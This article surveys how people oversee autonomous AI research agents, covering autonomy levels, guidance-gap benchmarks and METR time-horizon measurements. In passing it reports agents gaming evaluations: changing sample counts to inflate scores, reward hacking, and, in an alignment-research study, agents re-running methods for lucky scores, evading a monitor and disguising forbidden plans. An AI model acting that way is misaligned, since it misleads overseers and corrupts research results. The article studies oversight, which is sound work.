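# Human oversight of autonomous AI research agents, and how the need for it changes as models improve

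## What people do when they oversee a research agent

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out technical or scientific work over many steps, using tools such as a code runner. It is usually built around a large language model, which by itself can only produce text. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies tools, memory and instructions, so that the model can open files, run a program, read the output and try again. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next step within that stage. This excludes a chatbot that a scientist prompts line by line, because the scientist chooses each step.

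The idea of a research agent is older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Adam, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics that held rival hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Adam worked in one narrow field, whereas current agents work on machine-learning experiments, simulations, software and mathematical proofs, and can run for many hours without human input. People still contribute at every stage, but what they contribute varies considerably between stages.

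### One research cycle

Research runs in a cycle from question to hypothesis, experiment, analysis and report, and then to the next question. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes how an agent works through this cycle. One project in the guide concerned optimizers, the rules for updating a neural network's internal numbers during training. Muon, a newer optimizer, needs less memory than the standard one, AdamW, and the researchers wanted to know whether using the spare memory could improve Muon.

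Zimmer and colleagues ask a researcher to start by providing the question, criteria for judging an answer, software, data, computing power and any earlier work on the problem. The agent then asks about scope, constraints and metrics, and drafts a plan for the researcher to approve or send back. Most of the goal-setting happens at this stage, including the easily overlooked choice of which metric will define success.

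The next step is the hypothesis, the reason an approach should work, which the agent has to write down for each experiment. A person can supply a hypothesis, reject a bad one, or point to somebody who has already tried it. An agent's own literature search cannot guarantee that an idea is new. For example, several other groups had been working on similar changes to Muon, and Zimmer and colleagues left open whether their agent's combination was original.

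The researcher may specify the experiment's method down to the equations, name a method and leave the details to the agent, or let the agent choose. A person can approve each of the agent's actions, such as editing code, launching a training run or occupying a shared machine, or decide beforehand what the agent may access or change. Zimmer and colleagues confine their agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a mistake cannot damage the host computer.

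When the agent analyses its results, the person overseeing it may have to correct it. In one case, an agent ran out of memory and concluded that its method did not scale, when the cause was a large matrix that did not need to be stored. A researcher who follows the agent's work can ask it to look again, or stop it when it has spent too long on an unproductive direction.

The cycle ends with a report in which the agent records each experiment's goal, hypothesis, method, implementation, results, analysis and next steps. The researcher then checks the work, which may mean going through a proof by hand, rerunning code or looking up each citation, and decides whether any of it is worth publishing. Zimmer and colleagues hold researchers ultimately responsible for verifying what their agents produce.

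### Guidance and oversight

Some of these contributions are guidance, which is human input that helps an agent do the task, such as choosing the method, correcting a mistake or suggesting a direction. Others belong to oversight, which is the human ability to know what an agent is doing, judge it, and stop or change it. In Zimmer and colleagues' early experiments, an agent sped up the evaluation of its method by changing the number of samples used. The scores improved, but the comparison with rival methods was no longer fair. The agent had a working evaluation and a better score, so it didn't need guidance, but the researchers needed some way to notice that the test had changed. A stronger model might finish the same experiment without guidance, but someone would still have to check the evaluation settings before believing the score.

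An intervention is a single occasion when a person corrects, redirects, stops or takes over from an agent during its work. Checking means establishing whether a result is right and whether the agent obtained it properly, either after the work is finished or at a set point during it.

The same person often guides and oversees an agent, sometimes in one message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents that ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. A scientist who stops a run to fix a wrong formula is both helping the agent and controlling it, so a log that lists only interventions will not show whether the need for help or the need for control prompted the stop. Policy can also require control when an agent needs little help. King points out that operators may keep a highly capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

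### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's position have long been used in the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that use force only on a human command (in the loop), robots that a human operator watches and can override (on the loop), and robots that act without any human input (out of the loop). The OECD applies nearly the same scheme to AI in general, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes. When a scientist is in the loop, a research agent proposes a training run and waits for approval. When the scientist is on the loop, the agent starts the run itself, and the scientist follows the log and can stop it. When the scientist is out of the loop, the agent runs the training without anyone following it.

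*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial picture of a person in or on the loop with a causal test. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process yields output by default but the person can prevent, alter or override it. An approval button and a thirty-second veto window may look much alike on a screen, but if the scientist is away, the agent stops at the first and carries on past the second.

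Whether a person is in the loop depends on the decision. A scientist may let an agent choose its experiments but insist on approving anything it publishes, which puts the scientist in the loop only for publication. The timing of oversight also varies. Baum and Laux distinguish live monitoring from periodic review, where a person reads the logs of, say, a night's experiments and can only change what the agent does next. They add a third mode for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow, in which people set limits before the run and revise them based on how the agent behaves.

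None of these positions guarantees oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" on every command without thinking is in the loop but isn't overseeing the agent. Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for a person who is prepared and well placed to monitor the process consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risks. Human Rights Watch made a related point in 2012, when it treated a weapon as effectively out of the loop if supervision of it was very limited.

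### Levels of autonomy

Zimmer and colleagues describe five levels at which AI can enter research. A project may use several of them at once.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classical | Nothing; the researcher uses ordinary software | Everything |
| 1 | Consultant | Answers specific questions in a chat | Asks and evaluates |
| 2 | Typist | Writes code or text without running it | Thinks, reviews, decides |
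| 3 | Collaborator | Carries out one task, runs the code and iterates | Reviews each output, assigns the next task |
| 4 | Research associate | Works through a research plan, one experiment after another | Steers and audits |

At Level 3, the agent stops after each task until the researcher assigns another. At Level 4, the top of the scale, it goes straight on to the next experiment, for hours or days. Zimmer and colleagues call intermittent human review and course correction an integral part of Level 4, "not a fallback to Level 3". The researcher reads the growing report, adjusts priorities and refines the plan while the agent keeps working, then does a rigorous review at the end. In the terms used above, the researcher has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

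Other scales go further. At the highest of King's six levels, the system identifies important scientific problems and investigates them without human intervention in the discovery process. King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, because a system at a middle level may make an important discovery while one at the top produces trivial or incorrect work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) separates who does the work from who verifies it, so at one of its levels AI may execute an entire pipeline while people keep the authority to accept or reject the result. Ding and colleagues likewise separate execution from judgment, by which they mean deciding whether a finding is new, valid and sufficiently supported. A high level on any of these scales can therefore still involve a lot of human work, depending on what the scale counts.

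### Tasks with and without an automatic score

How much people have to check depends heavily on the task. In an automatically scored task, a program can measure success, for example by timing code or checking a formal proof. Proof assistants such as Lean verify every step, so nobody has to follow the argument, though someone should still read the theorem to make sure it is the one they wanted. An open-ended task has no fixed measure of success, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. "Can Muon be improved?" is an open-ended question that becomes an automatically scored task once somebody fixes a dataset, a memory budget and a metric, but deciding which improvements are worth a year of a group's time remains open-ended.

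A single project usually includes both work that can be checked directly and work that depends on judgment. Ding and colleagues observe that coding and execution can be checked fairly well, because a reviewer can run the program or compare a number, whereas the support for a new idea is mostly somebody's opinion of its novelty. They add that an agent may finish a manuscript without having made a discovery. The distinction matters when interpreting the evidence, because different kinds of evidence support different conclusions about how much people still have to do.

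People still review some runs that are scored automatically. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains that several human reviewers go through runs flagged for possible reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

### How to measure the need for people

The guidance gap is an agent's score with human guidance minus its score without it. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) measures this gap by giving agents the same research project several times, with the same data, required outputs and scoring but less and less instruction. In one project, about a system that changes over space and time, version B1 gives the agent the governing equation, the numerical formulation and the solver procedure. B2 gives only the class of equation and suitable numerical approaches.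 B3 gives the observations, the objective and a list of outputs, and the agent must work out the model and the method itself. B4 adds plausible but irrelevant information to B3. The full guidance gap is the B1 score minus the B3 score, while B1 minus B2 isolates the value of a detailed procedure.

The size of the gap depends on how much guidance the fuller version contains. *CompMat-Bench* (2026), a set of 94 tasks in computational materials science, also compares full with reduced instructions, but in 42 tasks the two are identical because the full prompt had nothing to remove. In the other 52, the reduced version omits either explicit guidance on method or implementation (34 tasks) or only explanations or hints (18 tasks). Averaging over all 94 would therefore dilute any effect of guidance. Written instructions are also a poor substitute for a colleague who answers questions. *PersonaScienceBench*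 (2026) comes closer by having a simulated researcher offer the B2 advice while the agent works on the B3 task. A gap near zero can mean either that the agent doesn't need help or that it fails even with help.

Interventions per hour and interventions per project measure how often people step in. Definitions vary. *Defining AI Agents* measures how often a supervisor must approve, roll back or otherwise correct the agent's actions, while *HAS-Bench* (2026) measures the human share of all steps. A faster agent can have more interventions per hour even if it needs fewer per project. Suppose one agent needs ten hours and five corrections to finish a project, and its successor needs two hours and three corrections. Interventions per project fall from five to three, but interventions per hour triple from 0.5 to 1.5.

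Counting per project avoids this problem but lumps unlike acts together. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials science, therefore splits the total into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap covers one-time fixes, such as a safeguard on which processes the agent may kill on a shared machine. Once the team adds a fix to the agent's reusable instructions, later projects don't need to repeat it. H_run covers the work of setting the objective, steering the agent at major decision points and deciding when to stop, which recurs in every project. A team's first project will look worse than its tenth on the raw total even if the agent has not improved.

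Interventions also vary in size. METR (2026) warns that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and that each failure will require more human labour. At the other extreme, Zimmer and colleagues found that their agent repeatedly stopped just to ask whether it should continue. A count of zero interventions may mean that the run was flawless or that nobody was watching it.

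Human hours per result is a closer measure of the human work a laboratory puts in. It includes time spent prompting the agent, checking output and doing by hand what the agent could not. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes software that would record how researchers divide their working time among such activities. The measure's weakness is that hours fall both when agents do better work and when people stop reading it. One remedy is to hold quality constant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes READY, a measure of how much human review a system needs to reach a set reliability target. Two systems with almost the same accuracy on their own can need considerably different amounts of review.

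The time horizon measures the model rather than the people around it. It is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance is one half. This does not mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. Among tasks near the horizon of one model, GPT-5, METR found that about a third always succeeded, a third always failed and the rest went either way.

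Many people misread the time horizon as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to much less than two hours of running time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Suitable tasks are scarce at the long end. In May 2026 METR marked its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

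The choice of tasks is the larger limitation in using the measure to judge the need for people. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored, and a 50% success rate is far too low for work where errors are serious and hard to spot. None of the tasks involves a multi-turn exchange with a person. METR gives the example of a model with a three-year time horizon. The measure would not show whether that model could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager gives a human employee.

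## Experiments that vary how much guidance an agent gets

Time horizons don't measure how much an agent depends on human feedback, but a few groups have tested this directly by giving agents the same task with different amounts of human input. Their results range from no detectable loss with less input to a score that fell by nearly half without detailed instructions.

### Full procedures and named methods

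The broadest of these experiments is ASI-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues built from 60 projects in 11 fields, including physics, biology, earth science and robotics. They tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, all but one of them three times. Agents averaged 50.91 out of 100 when the instructions gave the full procedure (B1), 29.10 when they gave only the method (B2), and 26.62 when agents had to find the method themselves (B3). Adding irrelevant information (B4) made almost no difference, with an average of 26.99.

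The guidance gap is therefore 50.91 − 26.62 = 24.29 points. The step from B1 to B2 accounts for 21.82 of these, about nine tenths, so most of the drop occurs while agents still know which method to use. Removing the method lowers the score by only another 2.48 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents struggle more with turning a method into a complete working procedure than with choosing one.

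In the example project described earlier, the B1 prompt even includes a rule for suppressing a common numerical error and the time-stepping formulas line by line, so an agent mostly has to convert it into code. The B2 prompt only suggests three families of time-stepping schemes. A specialist who tells an agent to "use a spectral solver" is giving B2-level guidance, which on average helped very little.

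The gap probably overstates how much guidance a supervisor could give on new research. Writing B1 instructions requires a known solution, and a supervisor on an unsolved problem would not have the governing equation to give the agent. By contrast, the simulated researcher in *PersonaScienceBench* receives no passages that identify reference results or expected answers.

The small step from B2 to B3 may also partly be a floor effect. An agent that cannot carry out a method loses little when the method is no longer named, and several of the weaker combinations scored below 20 either way. Some stronger combinations lost more: 6.0 points for GPT-5.5, 5.1 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.5 for Kimi K3 in the Claude Code scaffold. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 49.57 with the method named and 51.60 without, a difference within the variation between runs. Naming a method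 may help most when an agent is good enough to implement it but not to choose it, though too few models were tested to be sure.

Agents also used the most tokens (the units of text a model processes) and time when they had partial guidance. With the full procedure, they used 4.35 million tokens and 37.8 minutes per task. Compared with that, agents given only the method used 59% more tokens and 32% more time, and agents given no method used 25% more tokens and 22% more time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a named method commits the agent to a direction but leaves it to reconstruct all the details.

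The benchmark includes an older and a newer model from each of four families, so it gives some evidence about change between generations. The scores below are rounded. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model | Full procedure (B1) | No method (B3) | Guidance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6 | 29.3 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same reasoning setting | 62.8 | 40.9 | 21.9 |
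| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 31.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (one run) | 72.3 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.0 | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 44.4 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.8 | 27.8 | 28.0 |

The unguided score rose by 3 to 12 points in every family, but the guidance gap shrank only for GPT. In the other three families, the gap grew because the newer model improved more with the full procedure than without it. Some of this may be noise, since the gap's standard deviation between runs was about 5 points for both GPT models and nearly 9 for Opus 4.8. Even so, no newer model in the table scored as high without a method as its predecessor did with the full procedure.

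Extra computation closed part of that gap. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol to its highest reasoning setting increased its unguided score from 40.86 to 51.60, slightly above the average for all agents with full guidance. It also raised the cost per run from about $684 to $1,550. Moving Kimi K2.7 from the Kimi Code scaffold to Claude Code also added 4.1 points to its unguided score, more than the average agent gained from knowing the method.

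### Starting ideas from experienced researchers

An experiment at Anthropic found no benefit from a different kind of help, an expert's idea of where to begin. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 that look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. The agents worked on ten such behaviours, or alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

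Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent consulted a shared survey of the literature, chose a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

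closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before this training, and a perfect score is 1, so a method that moves a model from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the tests, so a method that fails to improve any one test gets zero. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

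For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The researchers all had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their ideas covered seven of the ten. The team implemented the ideas as written, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

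That contest favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The agents saw a score after every attempt, and their result was the best of roughly 150, while the human researchers submitted once and could not revise. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A researcher who had seen a zero might have fixed the problem quickly.

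The team then tested guidance itself by starting 30 new runs from the human ideas and comparing them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could switch to another approach if the idea did worse than the alternatives after a fair trial. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas did not help either.

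Chen and colleagues infer that current agents may not need specific guidance from experienced researchers to find good methods of this kind. They also point out that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help", because every agent read the same literature, which is full of human ideas. The researchers' suggestions may have overlapped with what the agents would have found anyway. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published technique. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training a model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question.

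Both groups also received a lot of the same human guidance. People had selected the failures, inspected the tests by hand and written the rules. Each agent's briefing named the tests and gave a one-line hint about how to improve on each. The experiment therefore measures how much a starting idea helps after people have turned an open-ended problem into an automatically scored one.

The agents still needed watching. An AI monitor reviewed all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, it built training data that copied a test's format while trying to evade a monitor, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan (some cases involved more than one of these). None of the 39 became a reported result. The trained models also got worse at following precise instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12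 points in five of them, a side effect that the automatic score did not show. These drops passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only larger ones.

In a further trial, Chen and colleagues replaced the small open models with an early version of Opus 4.8 and asked a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align it. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

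### A request to take stock

In another case, a much smaller amount of expert help made a large difference. *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes an experiment by Prolific, a company that supplies human participants for studies. Prolific used autoresearch, Karpathy's open-source loop in which an agent edits a training script, runs it, and keeps or discards the change according to a score. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had to improve a small language model's training on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. The score was the share of unseen pairs on which the model agreed with the label, and it started at 0.500 by construction.

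The loop went through 50 experiments in about eight hours, but five failed before the agent could start. Its final recipe scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. One earlier experiment had reached 0.508, but the agent could not reproduce that result.

A researcher then opened an ordinary coding session with the same model, gave it access to the results, and asked it to review them and propose something the loop had not explored. The model suggested using only pairs with a clear winner and switching to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. This combination scored 0.628. A variant with a larger LoRA, which the model proposed without further prompting, scored 0.648. The researcher had spent about five minutes guiding the model.

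Prolific also asked 305 people to compare the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the loop's two recipes to the original model about 52% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the recipes from the conversation 66% and 60% of the time, and these were the only clear wins over the original model.

In its notes on the tenth experiment, the agent had already listed LoRA among the directions to try next, but it spent the remaining experiments on other things. The researcher's help was therefore a reminder to step back rather than missing knowledge, which makes it look quite different from a B1 procedure. A program could send such a reminder just as well. Prolific recommends adding this kind of check-in to long agent runs and suggests testing whether a scheduled one would remove the need for the person.

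The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the person. The conversation was structured differently from the loop and started with 50 finished experiments to learn from, and nobody tried continuing with a neutral prompt. A company with a commercial interest in human judgment also ran the experiment only once, on one task.

Human judgment also helped in choosing between the two best recipes. The 0.648 recipe had the higher automatic score, but the 0.628 recipe ranked first across all the participants' comparisons, although the two nearly tied head to head. Another AI model, GPT-4, produced the labels behind the score, and Prolific suspects that the higher-scoring recipe reflected more of GPT-4's bias toward long, heavily structured answers. The participants checked the results but gave the agent no guidance.

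### Advice at different stages of a project

If a few minutes can matter that much, the timing of advice may matter more than its frequency. Agent Laboratory, a research system from 2025, lets users decide how often to give feedback, and its developers reported that human participation at each stage improved quality. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared several feedback schedules more directly in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes, all using GPT-5.3-codex.

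| Mode | Where human input enters | Valid runs out of 10 | Mean quality (1–10) | Papers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final review | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, paper draft, final review | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
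| CoPilot | All six points in the two rows above, plus pauses when the system is uncertain | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages, mostly as approvals | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot produced the best papers by a wide margin, while Step-by-Step, which had more interventions, did only about as well as Gate-Only. Early advice mainly made experiments feasible. On one topic, it cut the design from 240 conditions to 60. Late advice kept the paper's claims in line with its results, but it could not help a project that had produced no usable data. This is why the Post-Experiment mode had the fewest valid runs.

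One of the ten topics compared cross-validation strategies, which estimate how well a model will do on new data. Without guidance, the system reported exactly zero bias for all eight strategies and still wrote a paper. An automatic check passed the numbers because the experiment had in fact produced them. In CoPilot mode, the system received scripted instructions to verify that the strategies gave different outcomes, keep a slow one within the time budget, and claim only what the logs supported. The resulting paper compared nine procedures with real differences between them. Any competent supervisor would have been suspicious of zeros for every strategy, so this kind of help requires attention more than rare expertise.

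There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. First, Liu and colleagues wrote the interventions in advance, and no live researcher took part. If they already knew where the autonomous runs tended to go wrong, their advice would be better than what a real supervisor could offer. Second, the scores are hard to treat as independent, because in the cross-validation example they came from the system's own final review, which is one of the points where CoPilot mode receives guidance.

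It is also puzzling that Step-by-Step scored lower than CoPilot, because it covered all six of CoPilot's stages and each mode supposedly received the same input at the stages it covered. Liu and colleagues say that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but an approval contains almost no information, and it is not obvious why it would lower the score by two points on a ten-point scale. Either simple approvals replaced the useful advice in Step-by-Step, or much of the difference is due to chance. The number of interventions is also uncertain, since the paper reports 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in one place, and 19 and 29 in another.

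With only one run per topic, chance could have affected the results considerably. In a separate test of Full-Auto, Liu and colleagues ran each topic three times and kept the best result. This raised mean quality to 5.62 and closed about half of the gap with CoPilot, though only three of the ten papers scored 5 or more.

Guidance also mattered much less when the researchers scored only the experiments and their analysis. On 25 topics, CoPilot averaged 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596. The code was almost equally good in both modes, and most of the difference came from the analysis. An older autonomous system, AI Scientist v2, scored 0.419 with the same model, so better software contributed more than human input to this part of the work.

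### Why the results differ

The largest disagreement is between two results for the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model does not explain it. The model lost 20.8 points on ASI-Bench when it had to work without guidance, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment it did just as well without a human idea as with one. The tasks and the kinds of help were different.

Chen and colleagues' agents could learn from a score after every half-hour of training. A poor choice of method used up only one of many attempts, and the agents could find out by search much of what an adviser would have told them. An ASI-Bench agent has to produce a working model of the data without access to the reference results, so it may not find out that it has gone wrong. The help was also much more detailed in ASI-Bench, where B1 came close to a finished solution. A researcher's idea for reducing sycophancy was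 closer to B2, and on ASI-Bench the step from B2 to B3 was small as well. On that reading, the two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest, because in both of them pointing the agent towards a method added little.

Prolific's agent, however, had a score to improve after every run and still spent eight hours on variations of a poor approach. The scaffold may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents began each round in a fresh session, searched the web, ranked several candidate methods and read what four other agents had tried. When the team removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Without the forum where agents shared results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. These figures each come from a single run, but they suggest that the scaffold provided some of the direction that Prolific's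 agent got from a person.

In two additional runs, Chen and colleagues automated the request for something new by having an AI judge reject any method that was not novel enough. The agents then found methods that were more original and scored at least as well as those from ordinary runs. On a separate audit, however, the novel method did much better for one failure and worse for the other.

Sample sizes limit all of these explanations. Prolific had one autonomous run, and Liu and colleagues had ten topics with one run per mode. Chen and colleagues had 30 runs of each kind spread over seven failures, enough to rule out a large benefit from human ideas but perhaps not a modest one. ASI-Bench has the broadest evidence, with 60 projects and repeated runs, but its guidance is a fixed text that cannot be adjusted to what the agent does.

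### The same task with a newer model

Researchers can also study the need for people by keeping a person on the task and changing the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

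This measures human hours per result, with quality held constant. On this task the newer model saved about 3.6 hours of human work. The saving could come from better suggestions, fewer mistakes to correct or less need for direction, and each would have different implications for how a laboratory should supervise the agent. Both groups included people, so the ratio is not a guidance gap. To calculate one, METR would have to compare these results with what Fable 5 achieves on the same script without human help.

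## Agents working alone on tasks with an automatic score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar test, which the company repeats for every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People set the goal and the measure beforehand. Claude then rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again without human help.

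In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

These multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model starts from the same code. The comparison with a person is also limited because it stops at eight hours, and a researcher with a week might get much further than 4 times.

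### People with more time

In an earlier comparison, the outcome depended on the time limit. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) gave people and agents the same seven machine-learning research tasks, each with a starting solution, up to six high-end graphics chips and a way to score progress. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and compared them with attempts by agents built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

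With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Wijk and colleagues counted the best result from several separate attempts, so the experts' 32-hour score is the best result from four people who each worked eight hours.

The agents produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most were no better than the agents' starting point, but a few were excellent. On a task to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, both models found solutions that beat all nine experts. This fast trial and error gave the agents an early lead, but the experts gained more from additional time.

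Agents have improved considerably since then. METR includes RE-Bench tasks in the suite it uses to estimate time horizons, and by January 2026 the suite had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Agents also now seem to benefit from more time. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, typically needed several hours to overtake the best human idea. Neither result repeats the 32-hour comparison with people, so it is unclear how a team of experts with several days would compare with a current agent.

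### The growth of the time horizon

To estimate how long a task takes a person, METR contracts professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits the curve described earlier.

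Anthropic summarises the trend with four of its own models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours. For Mythos Preview, METR could only say that the task length was at least 16 hours.

METR's own figure for Sonnet 3.7 is lower. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure with colleagues at METR, put the figure at around 50 minutes, and METR (2026) raised it to 60 minutes after enlarging its set of tasks. The table uses the revised estimates where they exist. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

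| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | About 4 minutes | Not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
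| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Not given | Anthropic |

The apparent speed of progress depends on the starting figure. Going from 90 minutes to 12 hours in a year takes three doublings, or one every four months, which is the rate Anthropic gives. Starting from METR's 60 minutes, it takes about 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. Both doubling times are much shorter than the seven months that Ziegler and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025.

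In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements to tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and to some more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can score, but models did worse where the work required judgment. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

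### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

A horizon estimate needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, leaving few that could establish an upper limit on its horizon. As a result, the top of the confidence interval in the table is more than twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6, compared with about three times for Sonnet 3.7.

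Adding long tasks is slow and expensive. METR has to pay a professional for a week to time one attempt at a week-long task, and a reliable average requires several successful attempts. In the suite METR introduced in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks were supposed to take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

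The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR changed its tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though both figures were based on mostly the same models.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. Including people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The formula for exponential growth makes this easier to understand:

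h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

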